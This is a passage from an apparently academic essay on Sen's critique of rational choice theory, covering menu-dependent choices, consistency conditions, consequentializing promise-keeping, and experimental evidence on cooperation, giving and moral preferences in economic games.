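If Pettit is right, almost all of the argument in "Rational Fools" still holds, because it requires only that the second assumption be false. An economist who uses one function to represent both what people pursue and what benefits them, as Becker does, is still wrong about the woman who fights for independence. In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen treats equating the two as the central feature of what he calls "so-called 'rational choice theory'". Pettit and Hausman defend a broader theory, in which people can want anything, so on this point they and Sen are partly talking about different theories.

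If a person could act only on her own goals, Sen would lose his objection to the broader theory, because an economist could add considerate behavior to Maya's utility function and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Sen would also lose his explanation of how people can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs include everything they want. Binmore would be right that the cooperators had other goals all along.

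It is unclear how much Sen would mind giving up the objection to the broader theory. Anderson complained that he had offered no account of rationality, other than maximizing, that would make committed action reasonable. According to Cudd, he replied in 2001 that Anderson had misunderstood how much the maximizing framework could accommodate. Yet in 1986 he had suggested that a choice is rational if the person would not reject it on reflection, even if she is not maximizing any particular thing.

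If Pettit is right, economists would gain less than they might expect. Becker described people as having "a stable set of preferences", and economists rely on this when they use past choices to predict new ones. Those predictions can fail if commitments work by creating goals for a single occasion. Someone who had watched Maya keep the shade up on ten sunny flights, with nobody beside her, would expect her to keep it up on the eleventh. After she lowered it, an economist could always explain her choice by adding the missing goal, but predicting it would have required knowing which rules of conduct she accepts and when she thinks they apply.

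## Whether moral choices fit a consistent ranking

An observer who knows which rules Maya accepts can predict when she will lower the window shade. Some rules of conduct are harder to fit into rational choice theory, because what they require depends on what else a person could have chosen. Someone who follows such a rule may make choices that fit no single ranking of the options, so her good behavior would make her seem irrational if rationality means consistency.

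### The polite guest

Economists use consistency conditions to check whether a person's choices could come from one ranking. Contraction consistency, one of the weakest, requires a person who chooses an option from a set to choose it also from any subset that includes it. A diner who picks soup from a menu of soup, salad and fish should still pick soup when the fish runs out.

Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference rules out picking x over y on one occasion and y over x on another. It applies to any two sets of options that both include x and y, so it is more demanding than a condition that applies only when one set contains the other. Anyone who always picks the highest option in a fixed ranking satisfies both conditions.

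Now take a guest who likes cake but thinks it rude to take the largest slice. He takes the biggest slice he can without doing so:

| Slices on the plate | He takes |
|---|---|
| small, medium, large | medium |
| small, medium | small |
| medium, large | medium |
| small, large | small |

The first two rows violate contraction consistency, because he takes the medium slice from a plate of three but refuses it when only the large slice is removed. They also violate the weak axiom, because he picks medium when small is available, but picks only small when medium is available. No single ranking of the slices fits both rows, since the first would have to put medium above small and the second small above medium.

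The guest is not confused, however, because he follows the same rule each time, and without the large slice, the medium one is the largest. Nor could a trader take all his money through a circle of swaps, because the guest always takes the smaller of two slices. He might pay the host to put a larger slice on the plate, but in return he could politely take the medium one. A guest who grabs the largest slice every time passes both tests.

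Sen's best-known example is a diner who finds one apple left in the basket and takes nothing, so that someone else can have it. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Sen calls such choices menu-dependent, because whether she ranks an apple above nothing depends on what else is on offer.

Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, discuss a case about fairness from a 1957 book by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. An arbitrator measures how far each party falls short of the most that party could have got, and tries to make the larger shortfall as small as possible. Suppose four settlements would give Ann and Ben 10 and 0, 6 and 6, 4 and 8, or 0 and 10. Each could have got 10, so the arbitrator chooses 6 and 6, which leaves each of them 4 short. If a court then rules out 10 and 0, the most Ann can get is 6. Now 6 and 6 leaves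 her nothing short and Ben 4 short, while 4 and 8 leaves each of them 2 short, so the arbitrator switches to 4 and 8. The arbitrator has applied this standard of fairness correctly, though we might prefer another.

Political protest can follow the same pattern. In an example from Wulf Gaertner and Yongsheng Xu, a man reads the government's newspaper when he can choose among several. When the government bans all the others except one that largely supports it, he refuses to read any newspaper.

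Sometimes the menu matters only because of what a person can learn from it. Luce and Raiffa describe a customer who orders fish rather than steak in an unfamiliar restaurant, but changes to steak when the waiter adds that frogs' legs and snails are available. In his experience, only good restaurants serve them. In Sen's similar example, a person accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but declines when the acquaintance offers cocaine as well. Bhattacharyya and colleagues separate these cases from that of the polite guest, whose rule can't be stated without referring to the other slices. The restaurant customer wants a good steak, and he could explain this without mentioning the menu.

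### Consistent with what?

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) concludes that the idea of internal consistency is "essentially confused". Two choices cannot contradict each other the way two statements can. Whether they fit together depends on the person's objectives, values or norms, which an observer cannot infer from the choices alone. For example, it is reasonable to expect contraction consistency from someone who cares only about cake, but not from someone who also cares about manners.

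According to Osmani, Sen does not conclude that such a person has stopped maximizing. For each plate, the guest has a clear order of preference and takes the slice he ranks highest. He ranks the slices for the same reason each time, although the order changes from plate to plate.

In "Maximization and the Act of Choice" (1997), Sen extended this point to the act of choosing. A guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but she will not head for it herself. Sen calls her ending up in that chair a culmination outcome. A comprehensive outcome also includes how she came to sit there. She can rank comprehensive outcomes consistently, with being led to the best chair at the top and grabbing it near the bottom.

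Sen also thinks a person can maximize without being able to compare every pair of options, by choosing something that is not worse than anything else available. Such choices can violate the weak axiom even if she has no rule about menus. If Parfit is right about cases like Irene's, she may either save the strangers or drive on, even if the rescue would also save a dog. Suppose she can drive on, save only the strangers, or save the strangers and the dog. Driving on is acceptable, but saving only the strangers is not, because saving the dog too would be better. Without the dog, both driving on and saving only the strangers would be acceptable. Contraction consistency still holds, because an option that is not worse than anything in a large set is also not worse than anything in a smaller set drawn from it.

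### One slice, two options

Defenders of rational choice theory can reply that the guest only seems inconsistent because we have described his options badly. Taking the medium slice when it is the largest is a different option from taking it when a larger one is there. John Broome defended this kind of reply in *Weighing Goods* (1991), as did Pettit in an essay of the same year. If we separate polite and rude versions of each act, one ranking matches every choice in the guest's table. From best to worst, it is: medium politely, small politely, large rudely, medium rudely.

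The reply works for the guest, but as with bread and butter, the theory needs a limit on how options can be redescribed. Bhattacharyya and colleagues examine the extreme case, in which the description of every option includes the whole menu. Each option then appears on only one menu, so even a guest who chose a slice from each menu by rolling a die would count as consistent.

Broome treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. He imagines Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. Yet Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. If it is rational to care about cowardice, staying at home after turning down the mountains and staying at home after turning down Rome can count as different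 outcomes, and his preferences no longer form a circle. If Maurice had no reason for preferring home only when Rome was the alternative, Broome's rule would not separate the two outcomes, and the circle would remain.

This rule is a problem for economists who follow Hume, because they cannot apply it without a view about what it is rational to care about. Binmore wants rational choice theory to do without such a view.

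Bhattacharyya and colleagues instead distinguish options by what the person cares about. Choosing an item from one menu counts as the same option as choosing it from another, unless the two choices differ in a feature that matters by his own standards. For the polite guest, this feature is whether the slice is the largest. His choices can still be inconsistent under this theory. For example, his rule about manners does not explain why he would take the medium slice when the third slice is large but the small one when the third slice is enormous.

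This approach does not judge people's ends, but it requires us to know them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore think redescription supports Sen's argument rather than answering it. When someone's choices violate the weak axiom, either she is inconsistent or the economist has left out something she cares about, and the choices alone do not show which. Bhattacharyya and colleagues reject both the assumption that a violation proves irrationality and the assumption that some hidden concern must explain it. This seems right, and it means that economists have to ask about a person's moral concerns before concluding that her moral choices are inconsistent.

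Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, keep the original slices as the options. A norm first rules out some options, and the person then takes the highest-ranked option left. The guest ranks large above medium and medium above small, but his manners rule out the largest slice on each plate. This resembles Sen's description of Maya's courtesy as a self-imposed restraint.

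Bossert and Suzumura hope for a "peaceful co-existence" between Sen's criticism and the standard theory. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people do not always obey their norms. A man who loves mangoes and has not eaten one for five years may take the last mango, although he would never take the last pear. He weighs manners against pleasure, so we cannot treat manners as a fixed limit on what he may choose. Bhattacharyya and colleagues add that the arbitrator's standard does not forbid any particular settlement.

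### Dietrich and List's model

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, represent a moral theory by the reasons behind its verdicts. Their model lists the properties of an option that matter in a given situation and uses a weighing relation to specify which sets of properties outweigh which others. An option is permissible if its relevant properties weigh at least as much as those of every alternative.

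Some properties of an option, such as a slice's size, are the same in every situation. Others, such as being the largest slice on offer, also depend on the situation. The guest cares about both, preferring any slice that is not the largest to any that is, and otherwise preferring a bigger slice to a smaller one. The medium slice is the same size on every plate but the largest on only some, so we do not need to treat it as two different slices.

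The model also applies to a harder case, which Dietrich and List adapt from the philosophers Larry Temkin and Alex Voorhoeve. A health service must choose between curing one young person of a terminal illness, saving 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, and saving several billion from a very slight one. These treatments would produce, say, 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 units of welfare respectively. Many people would choose the 10,000 over the one, and the billions over the 10,000. But they would choose the one over the billions, because it seems disrespectful to let someone die to spare others a very slight impairment. These choices form a circle, so no ranking of the three treatments can fit them.

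Dietrich and List add a further property: an option is disrespectful if choosing it over some available alternative would make one person lose far more than anyone would lose if the alternative were chosen instead. Helping the billions is disrespectful only when the service could cure the young person instead. All three choices follow if any respectful option outweighs any disrespectful one and, otherwise, more welfare is better. These rules imply that the service should help the 10,000 when all three treatments are available.

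A planner who made these choices could still lose money to a trader who offered her the treatments two at a time. If she remembers that all three are still available, she will stop at the 10,000 and avoid the loss. Her choices are coherent under the model, but whether she acts sensibly also depends on whether she has noticed her options.

The model also still needs a rule about descriptions. If "being the medium slice on this particular plate" can be a relevant property, the model can reproduce any choices at all. Dietrich and List accept that we must first decide which properties could plausibly matter. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that politeness is not an intrinsic property of a biscuit, and concludes that a realistic model has to distinguish alternatives more finely. We face much the same question about which differences count whether we write them into the options or list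 them separately.

### Breaking one promise to prevent two breaches

A duty can depend on who is choosing as well as on what other options are available. Some philosophers nevertheless think we can represent any plausible moral theory as a ranking of outcomes and an instruction to bring about the highest-ranked one possible, a project they call consequentializing. If it succeeds, we can describe a person who keeps her promises as a maximizer too.

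Suppose Leila has promised to drive a neighbor to a hospital appointment, but breaking her promise would prevent Omar from breaking two promises that matter just as much. Many people think she should still keep her word.

| | Promises Leila breaks | Promises Omar breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Leila keeps her word | 0 | 2 |
| Leila breaks her word | 1 | 0 |

If outcomes are ranked by the total number of broken promises, Leila should break hers, since one is fewer than two. Suppose Omar faces a choice between the same two outcomes. If he keeps his two promises, Leila will break hers, and if he breaks them, she will keep hers. The duty requires Omar to keep his word, which leads to the outcome in the second row, but it requires Leila to bring about the outcome in the first. No ranking that they share can fit both choices, because it would have to place each outcome above the other.

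Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, denies that every moral theory can be turned into a form of consequentialism. He requires consequentialism to be agent-neutral, meaning that it must rank outcomes the same way for everyone. Others drop this requirement. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes how a ban on lying becomes roughly a ranking in which each person gives infinite disvalue to her own lies. Similarly, if Leila ranks every outcome in which she breaks a promise below every outcome in which only Omar breaks one, she will keep her word.

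But suppose Leila could break one promise today to avoid breaking two of her own next month. If all her own breaches count equally, she should break today's promise. If her duty forbids this too, a ranking that matches it must give special weight to what she does at the time of choosing, so the ranking will change as time passes. A ranking that treats one broken promise as infinitely bad has another problem, because breaking two is then no worse, and she has no reason to keep one promise when she cannot avoid breaking another.

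In *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, Howard argues that value can be agent-neutral and still leave room for duties of this kind. Howard calls the view "de se consequentialism", from the Latin term for thoughts about oneself as oneself. On this view, Leila and Omar could share a ranking that puts "I keep my word and someone else breaks two promises" above "I break mine and nobody else does". This again redescribes the outcomes, here from the chooser's point of view, and so avoids the contradiction. The redescription is reasonable if it matters morally who breaks the promise.

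Dietrich and List's model can handle the case with two properties, the number of broken promises and whether the chooser breaks one. Any option in which the chooser breaks no promise ranks above any option in which the chooser breaks one, and otherwise fewer broken promises are better. On this ranking, Leila should keep her promise and Omar should keep his two, although both apply the same standard. To extend the duty to Leila's own promises next month, we would replace the second property with whether the chooser breaks a promise now.

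The model can also represent a stricter duty that never permits breaking a promise. Under this duty, if Leila has promised to be in two places at once, every option open to her is wrong. A complete ranking of a few options always has at least one at the top, so it cannot represent a case where every option is wrong. People who think there are no real moral dilemmas will count this in favor of rankings.

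Even a ranking that matches all of Leila's duties may not capture her reasons for acting. Dietrich and List stress that two moral theories can agree on whether each act is right but disagree about why. Leila might get her neighbor to the hospital as promised because she owes it to her, or because she ranks the outcomes in which she breaks her word below all others. Both reasons lead to the same act, but the second leaves out her obligation to her neighbor.

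## What experiments show about self-interest and moral motives

Watching Leila keep her promise would not tell us why she keeps it. Experimenters try to identify people's motives by changing one feature of a choice at a time. For example, if people stop giving money away when the recipient can't find out about it, they were probably not giving for the recipient's sake.

Experiments can test whether people act as rational egoists would and, when they don't, whether they seem to be moved by sympathy, commitment or a wish to look good. They cannot show what anyone ought to do, since everyone in a laboratory might be making a mistake. Most experiments measure interests only in money. If a student gives up €5 to avoid an evening of guilt, the experimenter will record an unselfish choice, although she may have served her own interests.

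### Cooperation and giving among strangers

In a typical experiment, two anonymous strangers play a prisoner's dilemma once, for money. They cannot build a reputation or hope for a favor in return, so a player who wants only money should defect, yet many cooperate. In David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of 37 studies of social dilemmas, some of them repeated games, the average cooperation rate was 47 percent, with rates ranging from 5 to 97 percent.

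For *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024), Gächter, Lee and colleagues recruited 162 students in Nottingham and 160 workers from an online job platform. Each person played eight prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, without learning any results between games. The share who cooperated ranged from 28 to 49 percent among students and from 40 to 60 percent among workers, depending on the payoffs. A quarter of the students and 17 percent of the workers defected in all eight games, while 8 percent of the students and 13 percent of the workers cooperated in all eight. Everyone else switched between the two, so most people were neither consistently selfish nor consistently cooperative.

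Players cooperated more when the pair had more to gain from it. In two of the versions, each player got 500 points if both cooperated, and a player who defected against a cooperator got 600. If both defected, each got 200 points in one version and 400 in the other, and the payoff for cooperating with a defector rose in proportion. A player who wanted only money would have defected in both versions, but 49 percent of the students cooperated in the first and 38 percent in the second. In a follow-up with 1,609 online workers who each played only one version, the rates were 61 and 47 percent.

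It is less clear whether the risk of being exploited also discourages cooperation. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, compared 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants and found that this risk best explained why cooperation rates differed between one-shot games. When Gächter and colleagues reanalyzed her data using only the 36 games that meet both standard conditions for a prisoner's dilemma, the effect was much smaller and no longer statistically significant.

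Cooperation among strangers does not appear to be declining. In *Did cooperation among strangers decline in the United States?*, Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues (2022) combined 511 American studies from 1956 to 2017. Big Think reports that these studies had 63,000 participants and that cooperation rose over the period. In *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise between 1999 and 2019, in 254 studies with 29,249 participants.

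In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, divides some money with a recipient who has no say, so the dictator doesn't have to worry about how the recipient will respond. In Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, dictators gave away about 28 percent of the money on average. More than a third gave nothing, and about one in six gave exactly half.

### Paying to leave quietly

Dictators might give because they care about the recipient, or because they don't want the recipient to think badly of them. In 2006, Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes separated these motives by letting dictators leave a $10 game with $9. The recipient would then get nothing and never learn that there had been anything to share. About a third of the dictators took the offer.

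Someone who wanted only money would have stayed and kept all $10, and someone who wanted the recipient to have more would also have stayed, since she could have kept $9 and given away $1. Capraro and colleagues therefore consider the result inconsistent with any utility function that depends only on the players' money.

Dana and his co-authors also ran a private version, in which the recipient would never learn about the game even if the dictator stayed. Any gift went into the recipient's payment for another task. Almost nobody paid to leave this version, so the people who left the ordinary game were apparently paying to avoid disappointing someone or looking mean. They may still have felt a kind of sympathy, if they minded the recipient's disappointment more than the recipient's lack of money. But this is not the sympathy of someone pained by another's poverty, because leaving did nothing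 to relieve it.

People also give less when they have the option of taking money from the recipient. In an experiment by the economist John List, the dictator started with $10 and the recipient with $5. When dictators could give up to $5, about 70 percent gave something. When they could also take $1 from the recipient, the most common choice was to give nothing, though only 20 percent took the dollar. The option to take money may have made keeping the $10 seem fairly decent rather than mean.

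### Renaming the same choice

Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, explain such behavior with the moral preference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, people want to follow their personal norms (their own standards of right and wrong) as well as to bring about a particular division of money. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that change how a choice is described but not the money at stake.

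In the trade-off game, one person chooses between an equal division of money among three people and an unequal division with a higher total. More people chose the unequal division when experimenters labeled it "more generous", and more chose the equal division when it was labeled "more fair". Similarly, people in the ultimatum game turned down more offers when the instructions described doing so as "rejecting the proposer's offer" than as "reducing the proposer's payoff".

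The best-known renaming experiment is weaker evidence for moral preferences. Students cooperated roughly twice as often in a prisoner's dilemma called the "Community Game" as in the same game called the "Wall Street Game". But the name may have changed what they expected of each other. A player who wants to cooperate only with cooperators, like the shopkeepers in Sen's assurance game, would then act differently even if her values stayed the same. Tore Ellingsen and his co-authors tested this in 2012 with the names "Community Game" and "Stock Market Game". The difference disappeared when players moved one after the other, and also when only one player had a choice. The name therefore seems to have affected expectations more than moral preferences. The labels in the trade-off game cannot have worked this way, because only one person acts.

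Some renaming effects have also failed to replicate. In two experiments, dictators were more generous when the instructions described the money as the recipient's, to be taken or left, than when they described it as the dictator's, to be given or kept. Four other experiments did not find this difference. Capraro and colleagues nevertheless report general agreement that morally loaded wording can affect what dictators do.

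Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber tried to measure the norms themselves. They asked people to rate how socially appropriate each choice in a dictator game was, and paid them for matching the most common rating. People rated leaving the game quietly as much less inappropriate than staying and keeping everything. They also rated keeping everything as less inappropriate when the dictator could also take money from the other player. These ratings match how dictators behaved in both experiments.

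Capraro and Perc think that personal norms matter more than social approval in anonymous games. In one study, advice about what other people would approve of made dictators give more only when their choices were public. In another, dictators gave more after they had to state what they personally thought was right, and the effect carried over to a later prisoner's dilemma. This result may exaggerate the role of conscience, since someone who has just told an experimenter that sharing is right may not want to look like a hypocrite.

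Experiments on harmless lies provide better evidence that people follow moral rules for their own sake. In some versions of Gneezy's game, a lie earns the teller and the listener the same amount of extra money. A selfish person would lie, and so would anyone who wants both players to have more money. Yet a significant proportion of people told the truth.

### A contest between six models

In *Revealed Preferences in a Sequential Prisoners' Dilemma* (2017), Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues tested six utility functions on choices that 96 students in Zurich had made in 2003. In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Mutual cooperation paid each player 30 points, and mutual defection paid each 10. If one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector got 50 and the cooperator 5. Each student chose a first move, a reply to cooperation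 and a reply to defection, and estimated how often other students would cooperate in reply to each first move.

The second player's replies are good evidence of motives because the second player doesn't have to guess the first player's move. Forty-five of the students (47 percent) defected whatever the first player did. Thirty-six copied the first player, nine always cooperated, and six did the opposite of the first player.

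Simple altruism cannot explain the 36 who copied. If a student values each of the other player's points at a fraction *a* of one of her own, she returns cooperation only if 30 + 30a is at least 50 + 5a, so *a* must be at least 0.8. She returns defection only if 10 + 10a is at least 5 + 50a, so *a* can be at most 1/8. A student who is averse to inequality, however, may refuse to exploit a cooperator because doing so would put her 45 points ahead.

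First moves are weaker evidence of motives. Given how the students replied, a first player could expect about 16.7 points from cooperating and 16.3 from defecting, so even a selfish player had a slight reason to cooperate. Students also differed in their beliefs about each other. Those who copied the first player thought 67 percent of others would return cooperation, while those who always defected thought only 35 percent would. The true figure was 47 percent.

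Miettinen and colleagues tested models of selfishness, altruism, inequality aversion and *homo moralis*, along with two models by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin. In the conditional welfare model, people care more about the other player's payoff when their own is higher. In the reciprocity model, they also care less about someone who has just defected.

| Model | Adjustable parameters | Share of students it fits | Score after adjusting for flexibility |
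|---|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | 0 | 28% | 0.16 |
| Altruism | 1 | 44% | 0.02 |
| Inequality aversion | 2 | 60% | 0.28 |
| Conditional welfare | 2 | 82% | 0.26 |
| Reciprocity | 3 | 83% | 0.26 |
| *Homo moralis* | 1 | 83% | 0.33 |

A model fits a student if all three of her choices are consistent with it, given her stated beliefs. For the third column, Miettinen and colleagues chose the best parameters separately for each group of students who had made the same three choices. This favors flexible models, which can fit almost any set of choices. For the last column, they grouped students only by their replies. They then took the share of students each model fits and subtracted the share of possible results it allows.

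*Homo moralis* has the highest adjusted score, but other models ranked first in other tests. When Miettinen and colleagues used one set of parameters for all the students and penalized models for extra parameters, inequality aversion ranked first and *homo moralis* did no better than selfishness. When they estimated parameters separately for the four groups, conditional welfare and reciprocity ranked highest. Some of the differences between models are also partly artificial. The inequality-aversion and conditional-welfare models differ only in the limits they place on their parameters, and without those limits, their shared formula fits 95 percent of the students.

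The results are clearer about who was selfish. Almost half of the students replied selfishly, but only 28 percent also made the first move that would have earned them the most by their own estimates. The test assumes that players do not mind risk, so it may have missed some who were selfish but cautious.

### Inequality, mistrust and principled giving

In *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schneider and Shields (2022) tested more directly whether cooperators care about equality or the total payoff. They had 150 students in California play six versions of the game. Mutual cooperation paid both players $4 in one version, while in another it paid one player $4 and the other $6.

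Among students who would get $4 either way, 37 percent cooperated when the other player would also get $4, and 24 percent when the other would get $6. Someone who cared about the total would have been more willing to cooperate in the second case, and someone who cared about the worse-off player would have been equally willing in both. Only inequality aversion predicts the drop, and it was also the best single model of the students' choices overall.

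However, mistrust may explain part of the drop. When students in the same position replied to a player who had already cooperated, 37 percent cooperated in the equal version and 35 percent in the unequal one. The outcome was just as unequal, but they no longer ran any risk. But mistrust doesn't explain the whole drop, because students who played without knowing the other's move predicted only slightly less cooperation in the unequal version.

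Schneider and Shields also estimated what share of students belonged to each of several types. In the mix of types that best fit the data, 19 percent of students were selfish. Across the mixes they tried, that share ranged from 16 to 29 percent.

All the usual models of concern for others' payoffs assume that people like a division of money less the further it moves from their favorite in either direction. A dictator with €20 who most likes giving €10, for example, should prefer giving €5 to giving nothing. In *Testing the Framework of Other-Regarding Preferences*, Levati, Nicholas and Rai (2011) tested this assumption by asking students in Jena to rank five divisions of money, with 96 participants in each of five versions of the experiment. Depending on the version, only 54 to 79 percent gave rankings that the models allow. Unselfish students violated the assumption more often than selfish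 ones.

A student who ranks an equal split first and keeping everything second may think that if she isn't going to do the right thing, she might as well have the money. The models cannot represent her ranking, but rational choice theory can, because the ranking is complete and transitive. The experiment is therefore evidence against particular utility functions, not against the idea that people have consistent preferences.

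### Selling a lemon

In *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation*, Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2024) estimated κ, the degree of morality of *homo moralis*, from choices that resemble selling a "lemon", a product with a hidden defect. In each of two rounds, 453 participants in Toulouse made 20 choices between leaving the payoffs alone and raising their own while lowering another person's. In one choice, the decision-maker started with 200 points and the other person with 190, and the selfish option changed these to 210 and 100.

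A person might refuse the extra 10 points because she dislikes being further ahead, or because she asks how she would fare if everyone took them and she were the buyer. To separate these reasons, Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe sometimes told participants only that they were the decision-maker. At other times, they asked participants to choose before learning their role and told them that they had an equal chance of either. Chance determined the roles in both cases, but participants could more easily imagine being the buyer in the second.

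Suppose a participant gives a weight of 0.05 to the difference between the two payoffs. The selfish option gains her 10 points but widens the gap by 100, so she subtracts 0.05 × 100 = 5 and still takes it. Now suppose she also has a κ of 0.1. Once she considers that she could have been the buyer, she subtracts another 0.1 × 90 = 9. The total of 14 exceeds her gain of 10, so she rejects the option. A switch of this kind is therefore evidence of κ.

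Participants made an average of 10.3 selfish choices out of 20 when the instructions did not mention the chance of being in either role, and 7.4 when they did. Describing the choice as a sale raised selfish choices by 14 percentage points among people who knew only that they were the decision-maker. Among people who knew they might be in either role, it raised them by 3 points when the researchers compared different people, a difference that could easily have been chance, and by 7 points when they compared the same people under both wordings.

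The estimate of κ, the tendency to universalize, was 0.26 with neutral wording and 0.23 with market wording, which is not a statistically significant difference. The weight on being ahead fell from 0.19 to 0.10. The market wording thus seems to have reduced concern about inequality more than the tendency to universalize. These figures come from participants who changed at least one choice between the two rounds, but Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe report broadly similar results for all participants.

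These estimates assume that every effect of the reminder about roles reflects Kantian morality. But telling someone that she could have been the buyer may also make her pity the buyer more, and the estimate of κ would then include the effect of that pity.

The estimates also do not transfer easily to other games. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that two types described the participants well when the wording was neutral. About 55 percent had a κ of 0.12 and a weight of 0.33 on their dislike of being ahead, and the rest had a κ of 0.34 and no clear dislike of being ahead. In the Zurich game, a player with such preferences returns cooperation only if 5κ plus 45 times her weight on that dislike is at least 20(1 − κ). The two sides are about 15 and 18 for the first type, and about 2 and 13 for the second, so neither type would return cooperation. Yet 47 percent of the Zurich students did. The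 students differed from the Toulouse participants in other ways, but the estimates do not yet pass Binmore's test of predicting behavior in new situations.

### Whether economics makes people selfish

People who learn in economics courses that rational agents pursue their own interests may start to act that way. In "Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?" (1993), Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported that economics students at Cornell defected in 60 percent of prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 39 percent for other students. Students in other subjects became more cooperative as they approached graduation, but economics students did not.

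This comparison cannot separate the effect of teaching from that of selection, because more selfish people may choose economics. Choices in a classroom game also may not predict honesty elsewhere. In 1996, Anthony Yezer, Robert Goldfarb and Paul Poppen left stamped, addressed envelopes containing $10 in university classrooms. Students returned 56 percent of those left in economics classes and 31 percent of those left in other classes. The researchers used only 64 envelopes, but their result suggests the opposite of what Frank, Gilovich and Regan found.

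Later researchers followed students over time. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier studied students at the University of Zurich, who decided each semester whether to contribute to two funds for needy students. They concluded in 2003 that economics students gave less because less generous people chose the subject, not because studying it changed them. Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose found in 2011 that economics majors at the University of Washington were less likely to donate than other students, but that economics courses did not reduce their donations further. The courses did seem to reduce donations among students majoring in other subjects.

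Daniele Girardi and his co-authors compared students before and after four intermediate microeconomics courses with students who took other courses. They found no discernible effect on selfishness or on how selfish students expected others to be. Together, these studies make selection the better explanation for most of the difference. They do not rule out an effect on people who encounter economics only briefly, and a semester may be too short to show the effect of years in the profession.

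### Which results count for Sen

The cooperation and giving described above refute the claim that people care only about their own money, but Sen and his critics both reject that claim. If economists assume that people also care about equality, the total payoff, or what would happen if everyone did the same, they can explain much of this behavior as well as Sen can.

The results on quiet exits, harmless lies and labels are harder to explain this way, because people chose differently when the amounts of money were the same. If List's two groups of dictators were alike, his experiment also shows the kind of menu dependence Sen described.

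Even so, an economist can broaden the utility function again by adding a term for how appropriate each act is. Suppose a dictator in List's experiment values each point of appropriateness at $2. Giving $2.50 rates +1 in both versions, and taking a dollar rates −1. Keeping everything rates −1 if she cannot take money, but 0 if she can. Without the option to take, giving is worth $7.50 + $2 = $9.50 to her and keeping everything is worth $10 − $2 = $8, so she gives. With that option, giving is still worth $9.50, but keeping everything is worth $10 and taking a dollar is worth $11 − $2 = $9, so she keeps everything. This explanation can be tested if the ratings come from a separate survey, as Krupka and Weber's did, because they could have failed to match what dictators do. But it succeeds by including the norms that Sen accused economists of leaving out.

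Commitment in Sen's original sense is harder to establish. A person who refuses to tell a harmless lie that would earn both players more money is not acting out of sympathy with the other player's financial interests. But as with the woman who returned the wallet, guilt may make honesty the better choice for her. None of these experiments measured whether honest or cooperative people expected their choices to lower their welfare, or whether they would have acted the same way without the guilt.

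Experiments are even less likely to settle Sen's dispute with Pettit about whether people can act on goals that are not their own, because the two sides usually predict the same choices. Even if a participant refused to lie once to stop two other people from lying, Pettit could find a goal to fit her refusal, as he could for the member of Parliament.
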